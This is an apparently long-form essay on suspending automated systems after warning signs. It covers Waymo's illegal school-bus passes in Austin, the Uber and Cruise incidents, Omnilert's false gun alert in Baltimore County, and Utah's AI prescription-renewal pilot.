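A hospital that ends the pilot in week five will also never learn whether doctors catch nine in ten dangerous lists or only half, and it may turn down a tool that makes fewer mistakes than tired doctors do. This loss of information is a serious objection to ending a pilot after one bad event. It is a much weaker objection to suspending one, because the hospital can often go on collecting the same information without exposing anyone to risk. Doctors could write the lists themselves for a month while the tool drafts its own versions in the background, and a pharmacist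 could compare the two. The hospital could also plant errors in practice lists to see how carefully doctors check them.

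## Waymo and the school buses of Austin

In November 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, faced a choice much like the hospital's. The school district in Austin, Texas, had videos of Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses, sometimes while children were getting on or off. None of the cars had hit anyone. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day until it had fixed the problem. Waymo refused, and its cars were still illegally passing stopped buses the following spring.

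Texas drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, is out. A child may step out from in front of the bus, where an approaching driver can't see them. Most illegal passes do no harm, but one at the wrong moment could kill a child.

### Nineteen violations and an update

The videos begin on August 19, 2025, the first day of school, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district did not notice at first. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had not reported anything. The district reviewed its footage only after a similar event in Atlanta.

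On September 22, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a school bus, then drove around its front near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on October 17. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), the agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

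Waymo explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Engineers found the fault in October. On October 30 an internal committee decided to send out a correction before the next regular release, and the correction reached every car between November 5 and November 17.

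On November 5, the day the rollout began, Waymo wrote to the district that it had made "certain software updates", according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The district replied on November 20 with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). By then it had counted 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car passed a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made deeper changes and could guarantee its cars would obey the law. According to Pickford, Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment" and declined.

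Those five violations are weaker evidence against the update than they appear. The last of the 19 videos is from November 14, three days before the rollout ended, so some of the cars may still have been running the old software. The violations do show that Waymo's letter reassured the district too early.

A violation on December 1 was harder to excuse. Every car had had the update for two weeks by then, and the district's police said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when a Waymo car passed it.

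A few days later, Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which it filed on December 10. The recall formally recorded the update that Waymo had finished installing in November, so it made no further changes to the cars. In early December, the district lent the company seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," the district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

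The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, including one on January 12 and one on January 14 that involved a bus on a special-needs route. By early March it had issued 25 tickets, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported one more violation, on March 25, while children were boarding.

### What the later counts can show

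By these figures, violations in Austin fell after the update but didn't stop. There were 19 in the first 13 weeks of the school year, or about three every two weeks. There were at least seven in the 18 weeks between the end of the rollout and March 25, some of which were holidays, or about one every two and a half weeks.

NHTSA's figures seem to suggest the opposite. On November 6, 2026, it closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). But NHTSA looked beyond Austin, and the period after the update was much longer than the few months the faulty release was on the road, so most incidents could have come after the update even if each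 car was passing buses less often. Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can check this because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time. It is also stronger evidence in Austin, where all 519 of the district's buses have had cameras since 2024, than it would be in cities that rely on a witness with a phone. Los Angeles's school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations by Waymo, which could mean that the cars drove better there or that nobody recorded the violations.

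Another reason to doubt that one update could have solved the whole problem is that at least some of the violations probably had a cause other than the fault Waymo had found. Waymo linked only 12 citations to that fault, all from September 25 or later, but the district had recorded 19 violations between August and mid-November.

### The question a remote worker got wrong

One of the January violations had a different cause, at least in part. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order them, began its own investigation that month. It published its first findings on the January 12 event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026).

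At about 7:55 that morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three passenger vehicles then drove past the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car's software sent a question to a remote assistance agent, an employee who helps the cars in unclear situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The vehicle behind it followed, making six that had passed the bus.

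School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings in its headline. The agent's answer was wrong, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It has not published what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer or how Waymo trains its agents. If the picture was poor or the agent was under pressure to answer quickly, replacing the agent would solve very little.

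The software had stopped the car correctly, but the human check meant to make it safer led to an illegal pass. In the autumn, by contrast, the software itself had moved the car on. Correcting the software's priorities could not have prevented a wrong answer from Michigan. Both failures put a child crossing the street in the same danger, so it made sense for the district to count illegal passes rather than software faults.

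### Whether a good average answers the district

Waymo first defended itself by citing its overall record. When it announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The company also believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. No car had hit anyone while passing a bus. The recall report stressed that the sensors and software for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working while the cars passed the buses.

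The district argued more narrowly that Waymo's cars kept repeating one dangerous act, at predictable hours and near children, even after Waymo had offered reassurance. Pickford told the Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend once they get a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning."

A good average safety record is a strong reason to allow driverless taxis in Austin, but a much weaker reason to refuse the school district's request, which was for a halt at certain hours, not a ban. Suppose the hospital's drafting tool made fewer mistakes than doctors overall but kept writing "daily" next to methotrexate. Nobody would accept the overall figure as a reason to leave that error uncorrected, because the hospital could remove the danger and keep the tool's benefit.

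A stronger version of Waymo's argument is that a halt could itself hurt someone, because many passengers would travel instead in cars driven by people, and those cars may injure more pedestrians. A reader who replied to Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, made a similar point: being worse in a few rare situations may be acceptable if there are many fewer deaths overall. This could be right, but it depends on how the risks of halting and continuing compare during school hours, and the 12-fold figure covers all hours and streets.

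Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires knowing how often each meets a stopped school bus and how often each passes it. Waymo's Safety Board, the internal body that decided on the recall, looked at human passing rates, but the recall report doesn't include them. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record with school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo claimed to do better than human drivers. The two claims don't quite conflict, because Koopman was describing Waymo's record up to the time he wrote, and Waymo was describing only the period after the update.

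The district's figures allow a rough comparison between Waymo and other drivers. Its cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and Waymo's 26 or so are about one in 270 of those. If Waymo's cars made up less than one in 270 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in Austin, they passed buses illegally at a higher rate than other drivers did over that whole school year. Waymo's share was probably below that, because its few thousand cars are spread over several cities, but this is a guess.

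Most of the miles behind the average were also driven with earlier software. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, before the release that introduced the fault. Koopman warned that if the failures were new, safe miles with earlier versions could not have predicted them, and Waymo stated in its recall report that this fault was new.

Driverless cars also repeat mistakes differently from people. According to Koopman, only about 2% of drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras are caught again. Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault affects all of them until the company corrects it. A correction that works also improves the whole fleet within days, whereas a ticket affects only the driver who gets it. This is a good reason to expect Waymo to solve the problem eventually, but it doesn't help decide what the cars should do in the meantime.

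The absence of injuries is also weak evidence, because there were only about 26 passes. Waymo's point about its sensors is more serious, because the children's safety didn't depend on luck alone. A car that passes a bus illegally but brakes for any child it detects is safer than a distracted driver who passes one. But sensors can't detect a child hidden behind a bus. In January 2026, a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries, according to NHTSA, which is investigating separately. No school bus was involved, but the law on school buses is meant to allow for children coming out from behind a large vehicle.

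Waymo's refusal should be judged by what the company knew at the time. On November 20 it had a plausible cause, a correction in every car and no known violation since the rollout ended only three days earlier. The district was also asking for a guarantee, which no car company could honestly give. Refusing was defensible then, though not cautious. It was much harder to defend after December 1, because Waymo knew that its cars could still pass a bus that had been standing with its lights flashing for almost a minute, and it had no comparable evidence that the danger was over. By mid-January there had been 24 violations, and the case for a temporary restriction looks strong even if Waymo's claims about its overall safety record were true.

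### Between full service and a full stop

Koopman asked what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stand down when there is proof that its cars keep breaking a traffic law in a dangerous way, and whether people outside the company should have a part in the decision. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to produce documents on how an incident can lead it to ground the fleet or restrict where and when the cars drive.

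The district's proposed halt would have worked whether the fault lay with the cars' software or with the remote staff in Michigan, because the cars would have been off the road. But it would have covered more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours, and those hours are a large part of a taxi company's business.

Koopman suggested two alternatives. Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars, people who sit behind the wheel and brake when the software doesn't. The cars would then have kept meeting buses, and Waymo could have found out whether the update worked. Or it could have used the online services that track school buses to steer its cars away from them. This would have cost much less, but would have failed whenever a bus was late or its reported position was wrong.

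Waymo could also have gone back to the software it used before the August release, since it said the fault first appeared with that release. But that might have brought back other faults the release had fixed, and it wouldn't have explained the earliest violations. A simpler option after January 12 was to make any car that had stopped for a school bus wait until the bus left, whatever the remote agent said. This would have delayed some drivers behind the car by a minute or two.

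Waymo has since shown that it can restrict its service quickly. On April 20, 2026, one of its empty cars drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company began keeping its cars off fast roads that same day when and where the risk of flooding was high. It was still working on a permanent solution when it filed the report in May.

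Waymo also restricted freeway driving that spring, after six events in which its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the first restriction was to last until the company had improved how its cars learn about and respond to freeway closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. It began updating the cars on June 16 and returning them to freeways on June 25. The second restart condition was stricter than the first, presumably because the first had been too easy to meet.

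Waymo imposed a restriction within hours of an incident on a single flooded road, but not after two dozen illegal passes of school buses. The recall reports don't explain the difference. The company may have seen the danger to passengers on a flooded road as more immediate. Avoiding flooded roads and freeways may also cost less than suspending service during every school-day rush hour. Or Waymo may have become more careful after its experience in Austin.

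Koopman thinks states should consider something like the points system for human drivers, under which repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop operating or to avoid certain conditions. He says a person who had passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their license. Waymo got $300 tickets, or $7,500 for 25 violations, and paid them on time. Austin could not do more, because Texas has barred cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017. NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to stop operating during school hours, but did not order it to stop in that email (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

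### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

Two earlier companies stopped only after their cars had seriously hurt someone. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

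Uber had warnings before Herzberg's death. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and smaller incidents over the previous 18 months, although in most of them another vehicle hit the Uber. Five days before she died, Robbie Miller, a manager, wrote to executives that the cars were being damaged far too often and that some safety drivers were not up to the job.

Uber halted its road tests in every city after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Uber restarted in Pittsburgh that December with two people in each car, only in daylight on weekdays and at no more than 25 mph. It also kept the car's built-in emergency braking on, unlike in Tempe. None of these conditions required new technology, so Uber could have adopted them all in response to Miller's email. It would have lost a few weeks of testing while it found out whether his complaints were justified.

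The warnings about Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors controlled, were public. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 incidents that year in which driverless cars, including Cruise's, got in its way. That month a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet in the city while the DMV investigated. Cruise agreed. This restriction stopped short of a full shutdown, but it was poorly targeted. Halving the fleet should roughly halve the number of problems, but each car still on the road was as likely as before to do something dangerous.

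On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's staff had not told the DMV about the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and later brought some cars back with safety drivers, but General Motors left the robotaxi business in December 2024.

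Both companies had reason to worry, but few of their warnings closely resembled what eventually happened. Nobody could have predicted from a list of minor collisions that a car would fail to recognize a woman with a bicycle, or from a blocked fire truck that a car would drag someone. Waymo's warnings in Austin were much more specific. If one of its cars had hit a child beside a school bus, the collision would have been foreseeable.

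Arizona and California also withdrew their permission. Texas did not require a permit for driverless taxis when Waymo's cars were passing Austin's school buses, so it had none to withdraw. Under state rules due to take effect at the end of May 2026, companies will need authorization from the Texas DMV to carry passengers, and will have to certify in writing that their vehicles can obey traffic law.

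## A false gun alarm in Baltimore County

In October 2025, armed police handcuffed a 16-year-old in Baltimore County, Maryland, after gun-detection software mistook the student's bag of chips for a gun. Omnilert, the Virginia company that makes the software, said it had worked as intended. The school district had to decide how far to trust this statement, which was similar to those companies make about their own cars under the Texas rules. The district agreed with Omnilert, retrained its staff and kept the software running in all its schools.

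Baltimore County Public Schools was past the pilot stage by then, having introduced Omnilert in 2023 and connected all 165 of its schools by the spring of 2024. The police stop was itself an incident and also a near miss for a police shooting. The Public Justice Center (2025), a Maryland advocacy group, wrote that the stop "could easily have been fatal."

### From the camera to the police car

Omnilert's software searches footage from the district's security cameras for objects that look like guns. When it flags one, Omnilert's monitoring staff review the image and decide whether to pass it on. Trained staff in the district's safety department then validate or cancel the alert, and they notify the police only if they validate it, according to a statement by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). Principals also receive alerts, but only for their information.

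On October 20, Taki Allen was waiting for a ride outside Kenwood High School after football practice. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert sent an alert about the object in his hand. The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, reported that the alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the county police department.

By 7:06 the district's safety staff and the Maryland Safe Schools facilitator had looked at the image and canceled the alert. Allen and three friends later sued. Their complaint describes the people who canceled the alert as the district's director of school safety, a safety manager and a police sergeant, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). If that is right, a police officer helped cancel the alert that other officers acted on 17 minutes later.

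Kenwood's principal didn't know the alert had been canceled. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated, found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.

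Police arrived at 7:23. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that he had put the empty bag in his pocket by then, and that officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found only the bag. All four students say police handcuffed and searched them. They also allege that an officer thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem."

The district's planned check had worked quickly, but the principal could bypass it unintentionally, and nobody who handled the alert afterward checked whether it was still active. The message also became more alarming as people passed it on. Omnilert had flagged a possible weapon, but the police responded to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Ten people in the police department had received the original alert, so a dispatcher who knew that the call came from Omnilert could probably have found out that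 the alert had been canceled.

### Retraining instead of a suspension

Three days later the district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to GovTech's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. She rejected the idea of a comprehensive evaluation, suggesting that she and her staff already reviewed the system regularly.

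The Baltimore Banner reported that Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, initially called for a review of everything that had led to "police officers pulling up on a kid with guns drawn". By October 28 he was praising the district and the police for their response. He said they had examined the incident with him and shown him cases in which Omnilert had helped prevent bad outcomes. Jones, the district and the police agreed that staff should have training every year. Principals concerned about an alert would contact a senior district official, and the police would remind resource officers of their after-hours procedures.

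In effect, the district continued with a fix. To its credit, it knew why the police had come, but reminders are a weak remedy for a message that people can miss while looking at a picture, and weaker still if the message is rare. The district's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, but if the total were 2,000 over two years, each school would have had only about six a year, and a principal could easily forget the procedure between alerts.

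On November 7, Omnilert reportedly produced another false gun alert, at Parkville High School, and students had to move, according to the AI Incident Database's *Baltimore County Public Schools community*. This second alert shows that the district could not treat Kenwood as a one-off. It doesn't show that the retraining failed, because a system built to flag anything suspicious will produce more false alerts however staff are trained.

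The inspector general reported later that month. District officials said principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the district had no attendance logs to prove it. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, train executive staff and the police twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and said the report affirmed its account. The report did support the district's timeline, but according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), investigators also found weaknesses in school procedures that let canceled alerts reach the police as if they were active threats, which is a more serious finding than one principal's oversight.

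The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't consider race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not persuaded. Software that doesn't use race as an input can still make more mistakes with dark-skinned people, and only a comparison of error rates across groups would show whether Omnilert does. Davis also asked whether the principal would have contacted police about white students, a question that inspecting the software could not answer.

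The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026. Two days later, a spokesperson for the school district said it still used Omnilert in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). The contract, worth $2.6 million over three years, ends in 2027.

### What "worked as intended" can mean

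When a vendor says its system worked as intended, it could mean that the product met its specification, that the specification suits the place where the customer uses it, or that the whole process, including the people, is safe. Parents probably care most about whether the whole process is safe. Omnilert could support only the claim that its product met its specification, and it gave the public little evidence for that.

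Omnilert says it designed the system to flag anything that could be a firearm so that trained staff can review it. By that standard, the Kenwood alert was a success, as almost any false alarm would be. The company could have made the claim meaningful by publishing its alert threshold and showing that the image met it, but a spokesman declined to share the image, citing Omnilert's privacy policy, according to The Baltimore Banner. Allen, who said police had shown him the image, thought it looked like a bag of chips. The company blamed the lighting, the coloring of the bag and the way Allen held it, while the inspector general put more weight on the position and angle of his hand.

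The district also paid $560,000 a year for a monitoring service, and Omnilert's human monitors passed on an image that district staff rejected within two minutes. The monitors may have been told to forward anything doubtful, which would be sensible, but a customer would need to see their instructions to know whether they followed them. Omnilert also held its product to a higher standard in its marketing than in its defense. According to the students' complaint, the company advertised that its system could distinguish guns from harmless objects such as cell phones and hand tools. In *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026), Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, says that Omnilert's accuracy claims "don't seem borne out by real-world use."

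Whether the specification suits a school depends partly on how many false alarms it produces there. According to the inspector general's figures, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. So for every 10,000 flagged objects, the district received about 400 alerts, fewer than four of which required a call to the police. The students' lawyers treat this as a false-positive rate above 99%. Matthews points out that this overstates the rate, because some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

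Visible guns are rare in schools, so even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms. That may be acceptable where staff can cancel an alert quickly and reliably, but Omnilert can't promise that its customers will do so. The figures also make an alert's score hard to interpret. The students allege that the software gave a 90% probability that there was a gun at Kenwood. If most alerts have scores like that, the real chance that someone has a gun must be far below 90%, and a principal who takes the score literally will be far too alarmed.

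The safety of the process depended on the principal, the resource officer, the precinct and the officers who responded, none of whom worked for Omnilert. The district and the police were the ones who could have tested it. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols" against false alerts. That seems too strong, since the district had a procedure and its safety staff followed it, but the district had nothing to stop people from acting on an alert after it was canceled.

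By November 2026 Omnilert said that what happened to the students "should not have happened" and that a canceled alert has to stay canceled. This is consistent with its earlier statement if the product worked and the people failed. But the cancellation was an Omnilert notification, and its format was part of the problem. The company had an app that the inspector general preferred, and the district had let its staff rely on text messages, so they share responsibility for the missed message. Gilman said that the later mistakes of school officials and police don't necessarily excuse any negligence by Omnilert, though no court has ruled on that yet.

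### Missed guns and false alarms

Rogers defended the system by saying its purpose is to keep students safe. A serious argument for this defense is that a missed gun could lead to many deaths, while most false alarms take up a few minutes of a few people's time, so a school should accept many false alarms to catch one gun.

If missing a gun is 1,000 times as bad as sending armed police to a harmless student, it makes sense to send them whenever the chance of a real gun is above roughly one in 1,000. An alert that nobody at the district has reviewed might meet that threshold, but a canceled alert meets it only if safety staff wrongly dismiss a real gun more than once in every 1,000 cancellations. A principal who suspects such a mistake can ask the safety office to look again, which puts no one at gunpoint. The argument is therefore a good reason to make the software sensitive, but it can't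 justify the police response at Kenwood. Making sure that canceled alerts stay canceled would take little effort and need not cause anyone to miss a gun.

The ratio of 1,000 to one may also overstate the case for the system, because an armed stop can itself end in a death, and the students who bear that risk had no say in buying the software. A month after the stop, Davis said his grandson was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had found him.

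The argument also depends on Omnilert finding guns when they are there. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante. A student injured in the attack sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that its system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began, and that the company had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit detection. Those allegations are unproven, and a single miss can't establish how often the system fails. The cases that Jones saw may have been good ones, but without the number of real guns found and missed in Baltimore County, nobody can tell whether the system detects enough guns to justify its false alarms.

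### What a customer can ask for

A customer can ask for false-alarm counts from its own buildings, broken down by stage: objects the software flagged, alerts the vendor forwarded, alerts the customer canceled, alerts that reached the police, and alerts that involved a real gun. Averages from other customers are a poor substitute because cameras and lighting differ. In Baltimore County, the inspector general's figures covered two years of use, and the district should have reviewed such figures every month.

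It also needs access to the logs and images. For Kenwood, useful logs would show when each of the 15 recipients opened the alert and when each opened the cancellation. If a contract gives the customer the right to keep the image and show it to an investigator, the vendor can't use its own privacy policy to withhold the main evidence. The customer has to keep records too, as the missing attendance logs show.

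Someone with no stake in the sale should test the system on site. Utah's regulator similarly uses outside checks on a vendor's data in its pilot of AI prescription renewals. After warning staff and police, the tester could carry replica guns past the cameras, then phones, umbrellas and chip bags, at different distances and in poor evening light. A test of the software alone would not have revealed the problem at Kenwood, so the customer should also send practice alerts after hours, cancel them and see whether anyone still calls the police. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending officers, and such a drill would show whether they do.

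Finally, the contract should let the customer suspend all or part of the service without paying for the time it is off. A district that keeps paying either way has a reason to leave the system on. Partial suspension would have been especially useful in Baltimore County, where the safety office could have kept receiving every alert while principals received only validated ones. In a real attack, principals would then have learned of the gun a minute or two later. That is a serious drawback, but the district could have accepted it for the few weeks it needed to fix the notifications.

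The students are now asking a court to bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. That would be a suspension with restart conditions, which the district could have imposed itself in October 2025. But "adequate" is open to dispute. A clearer condition would be several dozen unannounced drills, some in the evening, in which no canceled alert leads to a police dispatch.

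## Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

Before Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions, the state signed a contract with Doctronic, a New York startup, that requires human review and sets out the stages in which physicians will reduce their involvement. In April 2026, while physicians were still approving every renewal, the state's Medical Licensing Board called for an immediate suspension of the pilot. The state refused the next day. Unlike in Austin or Baltimore County, the dispute was about a potential danger, since neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

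### What the AI may do

Someone whose prescription has no refills left normally has to ask a doctor's office for a renewal. In Utah they can go to Doctronic's website instead and pay $4, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* describes the steps. Despite its title, it is the final contract, which the parties signed in October 2025.

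1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician.
3. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests.
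4. The AI applies clinical guidelines. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or hands the case to a physician, which the contract calls escalation.

The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The contract lists 192 drugs, including antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. The list includes alendronate, the weekly osteoporosis tablet, but not methotrexate.

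Utah's laws do not allow software to authorize prescriptions, so the state agreed not to enforce some of them against Doctronic for 12 months, as long as the company keeps to the contract. Patients can still sue if they are harmed. Utah can't waive federal law, but the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had asked the agency for permission.

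### Three phases, and what counts as a case

State officials launched the pilot in December 2025, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), and announced it on January 6. The contract divides the pilot into three phases.

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
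| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after the renewal has gone out |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of overall performance |

In the first two phases, physicians judge whether the renewal was appropriate and whether the AI took an accurate history, screened properly for drug interactions and asked sensible questions about symptoms.

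Accounts differ on whether the 250 applies to each drug class or to the whole pilot. Medical Economics reported that physicians review the first 250 decisions in each class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the design the same way. The contract refers to the first 250 "patients processed through the system" and doesn't mention drug classes. The drug list has nine classes, so a threshold for each class would mean 2,250 reviews before Phase Two instead of 250. If the threshold is 250 in total, physicians would review about 1.3 patients per drug on average across the 192 drugs, and some drugs would probably reach Phase Two without a single reviewed case.

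Sources also conflict on Phase Two. The contract requires physicians to review every decision, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company will sample 10% of cases. The contract should settle both questions, unless the state has amended it.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of requests the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with it, any complaints, and a random sample of anonymized cases. This covers near misses better than most reporting rules do, because the disagreements include errors that a physician caught in time. The company must also report any harm to a patient's health that it learns of, but the contract sets no deadline for doing so, and the company may never hear of some cases.

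The state office's director can amend the plan in writing after consulting the licensing division, and Doctronic must follow any further safeguards the office prescribes. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to correct the failure, and the agreement lapses if that plan is inadequate. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

But the contract doesn't specify when the state should use these powers. It lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. It has no stopping rule and no clause on suspension, though the office could probably impose a suspension as an extra safeguard. Officials wrote in April that they could modify or cancel the pilot if it did not meet "safety benchmarks", but without pass marks, nobody outside the office can tell whether it has met them.

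### The board's demand and the state's reply

About three months after the tool went live, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office reported that it had received two monthly reports and had heard of no serious safety incidents, though an outside test had found potential weaknesses under hostile use. Doctronic had analyzed the cases in which its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated them as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. If the ratings are right, none of the disagreements was a near miss, but the company did the rating itself, using a previously published method.

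On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the program's immediate suspension "pending further discussion." The directors of the AI office and the licensing division replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), dated April 21.

The board complained that it had heard of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that people with medical backgrounds should review all such proposals in advance. The directors replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The board, whose job is to advise the state on licensing, was not among those reviewers. It had good reason to be annoyed, especially as Doctronic's proposal promised to share its benchmark results with the state medical board. But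 being left out in the winter doesn't show that patients were in danger in April. The directors also objected that the board had not agreed on its letter in a public meeting. They may be right about the law on meetings, but that has no bearing on safety either.

The board argued on clinical grounds that each refill calls for a fresh review of the dose, side effects and other drugs, and that patients without that review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The directors answered that the AI asks about all of these, escalates complicated cases and renews only existing prescriptions, and that patients must still see a physician at regular intervals. The two sides disagree about whether a chatbot's questions can replace a physician's assessment. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that patients' medical history or situation has often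 changed after six months. A chatbot can ask about changes, but it depends on the patient to know about them and mention them.

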